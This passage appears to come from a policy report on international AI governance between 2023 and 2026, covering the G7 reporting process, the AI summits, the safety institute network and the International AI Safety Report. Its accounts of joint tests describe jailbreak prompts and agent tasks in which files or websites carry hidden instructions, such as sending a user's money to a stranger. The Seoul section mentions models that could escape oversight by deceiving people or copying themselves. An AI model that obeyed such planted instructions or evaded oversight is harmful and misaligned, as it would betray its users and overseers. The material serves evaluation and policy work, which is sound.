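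The process has also lasted because it requires little of its participants. Companies decide how much to disclose, nobody inspects them, and governments have no duty to act on what they read. In a statement before the 2025 summit, CAIDP welcomed the reports but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not protect people enough. The leaders had themselves described the code as something to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. Three years later, the G7 has improved the reporting form but has not made the code more binding.

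Verification might drive some companies away. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports. Even without scores, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had submitted a report by the time of the Brookings evaluation. As an intermediate step, companies could state which parts of a report an outside auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they found, as Bogen and colleagues recommended. This would keep reporting voluntary but give readers a reason to trust some answers more than others.

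The best defence of the process is that comparable disclosure is useful even if nobody enforces it. Participants told the OECD that preparing a report helped them coordinate their own departments, clarify who was responsible for what and measure themselves against other companies. A business choosing an AI supplier can compare how several of them handle testing and security. Researchers can see which practices are becoming common, and critics can hold a company to the answers it has published under its own name. Bogen and colleagues make many of these arguments in their Brookings evaluation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among Brookings' donors, and one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the evaluation is one of the most detailed criticisms of the reports.

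These benefits depend on the reports being comparable, and those from the first round mostly were not. A reader could learn that both OpenAI and Anthropic used incident reports to identify risks, but not which company had more incidents or responded to them faster. Version 2.0 may produce answers that are easier to compare. If the OECD closed the website, the large developers would still publish their system cards and safety policies, and governments would mainly lose a convenient place to find and compare them.

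## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code, the British government opened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. It invited China, which had no part in writing the G7 code, along with India, Brazil, Nigeria and other countries outside the G7. It also invited the companies that build frontier models.

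### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain wanted the Bletchley Park summit to focus on the safety of frontier AI and to deal only briefly with AI in general. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the five objectives that Britain had set two months earlier. Participants were to reach a shared understanding of the risks, work out how to keep cooperating, discuss what developers should do, choose areas for joint research and show how safe AI could benefit everyone. About 150 people came, including government leaders, executives and academics.

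On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Rwanda, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own policies, including tools for testing models, and work with others "as appropriate". The governments promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

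The declaration put no limits on any model or developer. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ, and they did not try to define how dangerous a model would have to be before someone should stop it. But China and the United States both endorsed the declaration's description of the danger.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. It consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. China was not part of it. Executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI also took part.

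The outcome was the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023), which set out how governments and companies would test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. It called for tests before and after a model's release. The governments planned to exchange staff, collaborate on research, agree on testing methods and eventually develop common standards. They also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used, but only when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

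Britain described this agreement in stronger terms than the participants had used. In its summary as chair, it reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. In the joint statement, they "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments would "plan" to invest in it. According to the chair's summary, the companies also agreed to support independent testing of their next models. But nobody set a deadline for companies to hand over models, or decided what would happen if government testers found something dangerous and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

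Some participants wanted to go much further. The chair's summary records several of their ideas:

- turning the companies' voluntary promises into law
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, perhaps once it passes a certain level of capability
- letting governments test models early in training
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly
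- requiring an off-switch for AI that runs critical infrastructure

The participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France. The Seoul ministers took up part of the second when they discussed levels of dangerous capability, but none of the five appears as a commitment in the main texts from Seoul, Paris or New Delhi.

Two other results of the Bletchley summit lasted longer. Britain launched an AI safety institute, which other countries copied, and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on advanced AI.

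### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain jointly chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity, which here meant sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries and disadvantaged groups. According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers would ask "a limited number of participants" in the leaders' session to explain how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments.

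The leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union that had discussed testing at Bletchley agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduces with the other official texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They supported the creation of AI safety institutes and promised to keep helping developers put the Hiroshima code into practice. In an annex, they said they intended to build an international network for AI safety science, whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests together. The annex often uses phrases such as "may include" and "where appropriate", but it gave the group a list of tasks to work on between summits.

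Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a separate statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. A missing name does not prove that a government refused to sign, but the most detailed text on dangerous capabilities in the summit series lacked China's support.

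The ministers described two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might substantially help a terrorist group or other non-state actor seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

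The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Shared thresholds would have let American and Japanese testers, for example, accept each other's findings that a model had crossed one. But the statement that governments issued in Paris nine months later included no thresholds.

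### What the companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments also announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover severe risks. The companies included American developers such as OpenAI and xAI, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai agreed to the commitments even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the summit.

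Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and what it would do about them. According to the UK government, the framework had to set a threshold, the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it enough.

Suppose a developer fears its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Under the commitments, the developer would first set a threshold for how much help is too much. It would then test the model, perhaps by asking specialists to judge how far its answers would take a beginner. If the model exceeded the threshold, the developer would add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or limits on who can use the model, and check whether they had brought the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards were good enough, the developer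 would have to keep its promise not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise is stronger than anything in the numbered actions of the Hiroshima code. It covers developing a model as well as releasing it, which matters because a model can do damage before release if somebody steals it or it acts outside its developer's control.

The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The companies said they would take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". A company under commercial pressure could set a threshold so high that its models would never reach it, or raise the threshold once a model did. Two companies could also judge the same model differently without either breaking its promise. Shared government thresholds would have reduced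 this problem, which is one reason it mattered that the ministers failed to produce them by the Paris summit.

The commitments also have no legal force. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies them as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025, but it is uncertain how many of the companies met that deadline. In their Paris statement, the governments give no figure and only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The list of companies was also still growing. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that Britain added more organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

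Some companies had the main elements in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds of this kind, and Anthropic reported running evaluations "at defined intervals" to look for warning signs. These are the companies' own accounts, and they show that a company has a procedure, but not that it would follow it if that meant giving up an expensive model while a competitor released one.

### Paris, February 2025

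France called the third summit the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Participants came from more than 100 countries. The French government divided the work into five streams: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust, and global governance. Shortly before the summit, Velasco explained in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that safety was one part of the stream on trust.

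The wider agenda did lead to new projects. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support public-interest AI with data, technical help and money. The summit was the first in the series to discuss AI and energy, and governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, in partnership with the International Energy Agency. They also welcomed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI.

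But the governments said very little about frontier risks. In one short paragraph on trust and safety, they praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mainly means false or misleading information. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then.

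News reports said that 60 or 61 countries signed the Paris statement. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a copy of the statement, lists 58 states, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57. It also lists the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the UN and the OECD, as well as universities, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face. The news totals may have included later signatures or international bodies. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

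The American and British governments openly declined to sign. The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reasons, but Vice President JD Vance had made his views clear in a speech at the summit. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, NPR reported (Shivaram, 2025). He also warned against regulating AI too cautiously. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier and was already criticising the warier approach of its predecessor, which had agreed to both the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

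Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated these reasons in a letter five months later. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to pass a law on AI. Britain's objections seem to have differed from those of the United States, since Vance worried about too much regulation.

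Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The declaration partly supports Britain's explanation, because it covers only civil uses of AI and hardly mentions security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no more detailed on governance or national security. Britain's stated reasons therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless it had lowered its expectations in the meantime.

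The refusals also broke up the small allied group. The other eight countries and the European Commission signed the Paris statement, but they could hardly coordinate on frontier models without the United States, where most of those models are built. The future of the series was in doubt too. Velasco had noted before the summit that there were no public plans for another. The Paris statement lists several later AI meetings, including one in Kigali and one in Thailand, but does not mention a fourth summit in the series.

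### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, a year later. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune, 2026). India wanted to show how AI could help countries develop. Its government organised the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

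The Indian government announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, counting international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next several days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It already includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, and adding those two gives 89 countries and two organisations, which matches the total of 91.

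The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. Of the original 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye have not endorsed it.

The governments compromised on content to win this wide support, and the declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" calls security important and endorses voluntary measures led by industry. The governments also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and advice. It could help a country without its own testing institute, but using it is optional and it gives nobody access to an unreleased model.

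In most of the declaration, the governments "take note" of a new initiative and describe it as voluntary, a word that appears ten times in a fairly short text. The initiatives include a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. No government used the declaration to promise money for any of them, set a deadline or agree to report on progress.

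The negotiators had also nearly finished the declaration before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February and circulated to EU officials, is almost identical to the final version. Officials normally settle a summit text in advance, but this means that whatever the leaders learned or discussed in New Delhi had little effect on what their governments agreed.

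AI companies made a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, to improve how they measure the use of AI in the economy and how they test models in different languages and cultures. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, according to *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group. Testing in different languages has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. Despite the word "frontier" in the title, the commitments as The Asia Group describes them are about usefulness and fairness, and do not extend the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold.

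### The hosts through 2028

The declaration does not name the next host. Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would hold the 2027 summit in Geneva and work with the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Both governments volunteered, and the declaration's 91 endorsers did not set up a rota or give either host a mandate.

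The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as spreading the benefits of AI and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss government has left room in the programme for new developments, and will hold consultations and smaller events beforehand. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of overall coordination. Her experience may help, because CERN is a permanent scientific body with members from many countries.

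Switzerland expects the two-day main event of the 2027 Geneva summit to cost about six million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is more than three times what GPAI's secretariat could have collected from its members in a year. Governments apparently find it easier to fund a summit than the staff who would work between summits, perhaps because the host gets the publicity.

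The gaps between summits are growing. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva will be 16 months. Longer gaps give hosts more time to prepare, but developers can release several generations of models in that time.

| Summit | Governments behind the main texts | Subject | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
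| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; on testing, ten countries and the EU | Severe risks from frontier AI | A British testing institute and a scientific report; some participants asked to report back at Seoul |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Company frameworks due before Paris; no shared thresholds in the Paris statement |
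| Paris, February 2025 | 57 states and the European Commission, without the US or UK | Public-interest AI, jobs, energy, innovation and governance | A public-interest platform and plans for observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Development and practical use of AI | Voluntary platforms and guidelines, with no common system of reporting |

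### Did wider participation weaken the summits?

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, described how the summits moved from discussing existential risks at Bletchley to focusing on AI's practical effects in New Delhi. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited India with having "widened the lens". Many observers agree that the series changed in this way, but they disagree about whether the change was a loss.

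Velasco argued even before the Paris summit that the summits were losing their purpose. She accepted that a broad agenda draws attention to important issues and helps people see how they are connected, but she thought the drawbacks were greater. Leaders and executives can attend only so many meetings, and the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN already discuss AI in general. A broad agenda also prevents senior people from studying any subject closely and makes it harder for each new host to build on the last one's work. She wanted the summits to focus on advanced AI and work closely with the safety institutes, because no other major forum did so. She also thought the Seoul commitments could not have come from a meeting made up mainly of governments, such as the G7.

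Her warning about attendance has not come true so far. More countries came to New Delhi than to any earlier summit, including several heads of government, and the leading American companies still made promises there. Her warning about continuity seems much more accurate. The Seoul ministers wanted proposals on thresholds before Paris, but the Paris statement has none, and the main text of the New Delhi declaration does not mention the subject. The governments also did not use either declaration to check what the companies had done about their Seoul promises.

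The case for a wider series rests on the interests of countries that do not build frontier models. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at the borders of the ten countries in the allied group, and governments outside it have good reason to resent rules they had no part in writing. Many participants at Bletchley also thought that frontier risks required governments to "look beyond traditional groupings", according to the British summary. For poorer countries, using AI in health, farming and education is more urgent than testing models they cannot afford to build, so they are unlikely to keep sending ministers to a summit that is only about catastrophic risks.

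The broader agenda may also have kept the series going. In early 2025, the Paris summit had no announced successor, and the new American government did not want to discuss safety. A summit on economic development gave Washington something it could endorse. The series now has hosts until 2028. But nobody can know whether a narrower summit would have failed in 2026, because nobody tried to hold one.

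The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington probably did more to remove frontier risks from the agenda than the growing number of countries did. France and India each chose a different subject, and the United States no longer pressed for discussion of frontier risks. Larger numbers do make strong wording harder to agree on, since every extra government can ask for a change. But the 28 countries at Bletchley already included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and they agreed to a text about catastrophic harm. Twenty-six of the same 28 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention such harm.

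The long list of endorsements is also weak evidence of legitimacy. Governments as hostile to one another as Iran and Israel could endorse the New Delhi text because it required almost nothing of them. Their endorsements show that they are willing to keep meeting, which has some value if a later host proposes something more demanding, but not that they would accept a common test for dangerous models or warn each other of an incident.

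Ten countries and the European Union met separately at Bletchley and Seoul and produced the most specific government work, without excluding anyone from the wider summit. At Seoul, the leaders of this group agreed on cooperation between safety institutes one day, and a much larger group of ministers discussed severe risks, innovation and development the next. The Paris and New Delhi declarations have no equivalent part for a smaller group. Losing this smaller format probably harmed cooperation on frontier AI more than adding sixty countries did.

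Velasco and colleagues reached a similar view in a July 2026 update to their study of the series. They credited Paris and New Delhi with widening international participation, but found that informal organisation and agendas set by each host still limited the summits' long-term effect on policy. They recommended a more durable secretariat, as well as two tracks of participation and separate technical meetings so that public engagement would not crowd out work on frontier AI. Switzerland could do much of this without a new institution. It could invite governments that test frontier models to meet before June 2027, ask the companies to report on their Seoul frameworks, and put the unfinished question of thresholds back on the agenda. None of this would matter much unless the United States took part, and its endorsement of the New Delhi text gives little indication of whether it would.

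## Joint testing and shared science, 2023 to 2026

Most members of the small allied group from Bletchley and Seoul have kept working together through a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Both continue between summits, regardless of who hosts the next one.

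### The network's members and money

In May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition" to form the network, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They set no budget and no rule for admitting members.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text and could have joined, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. Kenya had not signed the text. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, both G7 countries, therefore take part only through the EU. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026.

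The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as chair. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, they chose four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with a wider range of countries. They also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments should have, including transparency and reproducibility, but none of the six concerns how much risk is acceptable.

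Governments and foundations pledged more than 11 million US dollars at the meeting for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. None of the money was for running the network, and the governments planned to spend their share through their own agencies. South Korea pledged 1.8 million dollars a year for four years and Australia about 1.4 million a year. The United States pledged 3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. Two foundations and a fund backed by AI developers and philanthropists promised another 4.25 million.

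### Three joint tests

American, British and Singaporean specialists had finished the first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that anyone could download, for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes something up when it is supposed to rely on a text that the user supplies. NIST reported that small differences in method and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance could affect the results. For example, two institutes could report different scores for the same model if one let it reason through a science question and the other asked only for the answer.

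Singapore led the second test, on whether safeguards work in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, lists Japan and Britain as leaders too. Every member took part except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

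They started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. People and machines translated the prompts, and native speakers checked them. Singapore then ran the tests and used a third model to assess whether each response was acceptable. Human reviewers also assessed the responses, and their verdict counted when it differed from the model's.

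The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The safeguards worked best at protecting intellectual property and worst against jailbreaking. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. The institutes concluded that a model could judge responses first, but that people still had to check its judgments, especially for mixed responses like these.

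The teams also found it hard to ask the same question in ten languages. A literal translation could leave English names in a Telugu prompt or refer to a Japanese celebrity whom French speakers would not know. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would be impolite, the models tended to avoid one. Human reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

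The computer set-up could also affect the results, so Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different systems. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run for each language. Vij and colleagues called the findings "indicative" because the tests covered only two models and most languages had few reviewers.

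The third test covered AI agents. The network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests. The United States was again the only member that did not take part.

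For fraud and leaks, the institutes used 158 tasks, half on each subject, in English and eight other languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, do not name the two models, but describe one as larger and closed, meaning that its developer does not release the weights, and the other as smaller and open. Each agent could use simulated tools, for instance to read a file or send a message, and faced three kinds of task:

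- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not carry out the hidden instruction. It failed if it refused the user's harmless request.
- The user asked for something harmless but risky or unclear, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked what to do.

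An agent could not score well just by refusing everything. But on the third kind of task, it also failed if it could not use the tools, so a low score might mean it was incompetent rather than unsafe. To help tell the difference, reviewers recorded whether its answers were clear, consistent and free of invented details.

The institutes applied several lessons from the second test. They used two models as judges and translated the instructions for agents and judges as well as the tasks. They also wrote the simulated tools by hand, because the language model that imitated tools in some of the original tests could respond differently each time. The handwritten tools made the results easier to compare but the tests less realistic. France and South Korea ran their own variations, and the cybersecurity teams analysed the effects of different prompts and of bugs in their virtual machines (simulated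 computers).

The institutes ran all three tests mainly to improve their methods. Four of the five models were open, so they could test them without special permission from the developer. The institutes gained practice in working together, but their governments learned little about the newest and most dangerous models.

### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would still test models for national security risks, but would also study foreign AI systems and resist what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation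 of American technology.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2024, the members had wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations", but they now spoke of trust, which they said would help people and businesses adopt AI.

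The network's new name matters less than the smaller American role. The network had worked on testing methods from the start, and the British institute kept studying severe risks under its own new name. But the United States had given up the chair and missed two joint tests. Its institute was renamed four months after the second test came out, so the renaming cannot explain its absence from that test. The change of president in January 2025 might explain it, although the other members must have done much of the work before then.

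The United States stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST said that the "preliminary consensus" there reflected much of the centre's own work. But the centre has since been hard to run because one director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By November, it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Its budget was 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

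By then, the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money.

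Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through its partners. In late October, Scale AI published a test, developed with the centre, of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the possible danger, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test is closer to the severe risks discussed at Seoul than anything in the network's second joint test, but the network's other members had no announced part in it.

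### Guidance in place of a fourth test

In July 2026, the members met in Seoul, showed one another their testing tools and discussed problems with testing agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's account of the meeting, does not mention a fourth joint test. The main result was the network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for independent organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

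It addresses the problem from the first joint test. Testers comparing models should always score the answers the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. To find out the most a model can do, testers may need to change the prompt several times, but they should record each change and its effect. They should also check any automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

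The institutes published the prompts from their second test so that others could use them. Developers might train new models on them, deliberately or not, which would raise the scores without making the models safer. The network recommends keeping some questions or answers private. In an article for the network, the Canadian institute suggested that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons.

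The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Governments would need these to judge whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control, the two dangers that ministers described at Seoul. The network may cover them later and plans to focus on agents next. Starting with the easiest kind of test was reasonable, but the members took 20 months to agree on guidance for it.

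### What happens after a bad result

The network cannot make a company submit a model for testing, so each member has to obtain access through its own laws or agreements. In the United States, developers often give the federal centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none, so that it can test what the models can do, according to NIST (2026). Testers from other US agencies may take part, but membership of the network does not entitle Japan or Kenya to the same access.

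The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The United States might share a classified result with Britain, a close intelligence partner, but the Seoul text did not create a way to share one with all ten members. It mentions only exchanging information about models "as appropriate".

If British testers found that an unreleased American model could plan an attack on a power grid, they could warn the developer, their own ministers and their American colleagues. The network could not delay the model's release or make its other members restrict it. The members have not agreed on what test result would mean a model is too dangerous. Interpreting results was one of their priorities in 2024, but they left it out of their 2026 guidance.

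Shared methods can still help a government that has powers of its own. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' safety tests to be valid and reproducible. If members of the network agreed on how to meet that standard, EU officials could use the network's methods when they examined a company's tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the beginning. An interim edition appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. The team also published two short updates in late 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

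About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate experts to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and a team of independent researchers decide what to write. The British AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

Governments do not have to approve the report, as they do the UN climate panel's summaries, so they cannot weaken its conclusions, and the researchers can finish it in about a year. But governments can also more easily ignore a report they have not approved.

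At Seoul, the allied leaders said they intended to use such reports to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". The New Delhi Declaration came out less than three weeks after the report's 2026 edition and does not mention it. Officials can use the report to brief ministers or write rules at home, but no government has to respond to its findings. The researchers mainly review published work, so they can tell governments little about a secret test of an unreleased model.

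### How permanent they are

| Feature | Network of institutes | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing mandate | A shared ambition from Seoul, with no end date | A request from Bletchley, continued by later editions |
| Secretariat | None of its own; Britain coordinates | Staff at the British institute |
| Budget | None of its own; members pay for their own work | None of its own; relies on British support |
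| Membership rule | The same ten since 2024; no rule in the Seoul text | Governments and international bodies nominate the panel |
| Decision rule | None in the Seoul text | The chair and writers decide the content |
| Follow-up | Joint publications, but no check on whether members use them | New editions, but governments need not respond |

The report is closer to a permanent body because it has staff, comes out regularly and has a clear way to settle its content. The network has more of the practical expertise that governments would need in a crisis. Both depend heavily on Britain, and a British government that wanted to save money could weaken both by cutting one institute.

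The network kept all its members when the United States changed administrations and gave up the chair, which suggests that they value the contact, though membership also requires little of them. The three joint tests came out within eight months of one another, before the network changed its name. Since then, the members have turned to meetings, articles and guidance, which need less shared work and no agreement about a particular model.

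## The G20 and AI, 2019 to 2026

China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the network of testing institutes. The G20's texts on AI therefore give some idea of what these governments and America's allies can agree on.

### The Osaka principles of 2019

The G20 first discussed AI in June 2019, when trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba under Japan's presidency, according to The Japan Times (2019). The OECD had adopted its AI principles less than three weeks earlier, and the main question was whether the G20 would accept them. Six of the G20's nineteen states had not signed up to the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

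G20 ministers attached the G20 AI Principles to their statement (G20, 2019), and the leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit three weeks later. Nearly all the wording comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the principles, those who build or run AI should use it to benefit people, treat them fairly, be open about how it works, keep it safe and answer for the results. Even China and Russia accepted the line that "AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values".

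| Part of the OECD text | G20 version |
|---|---|
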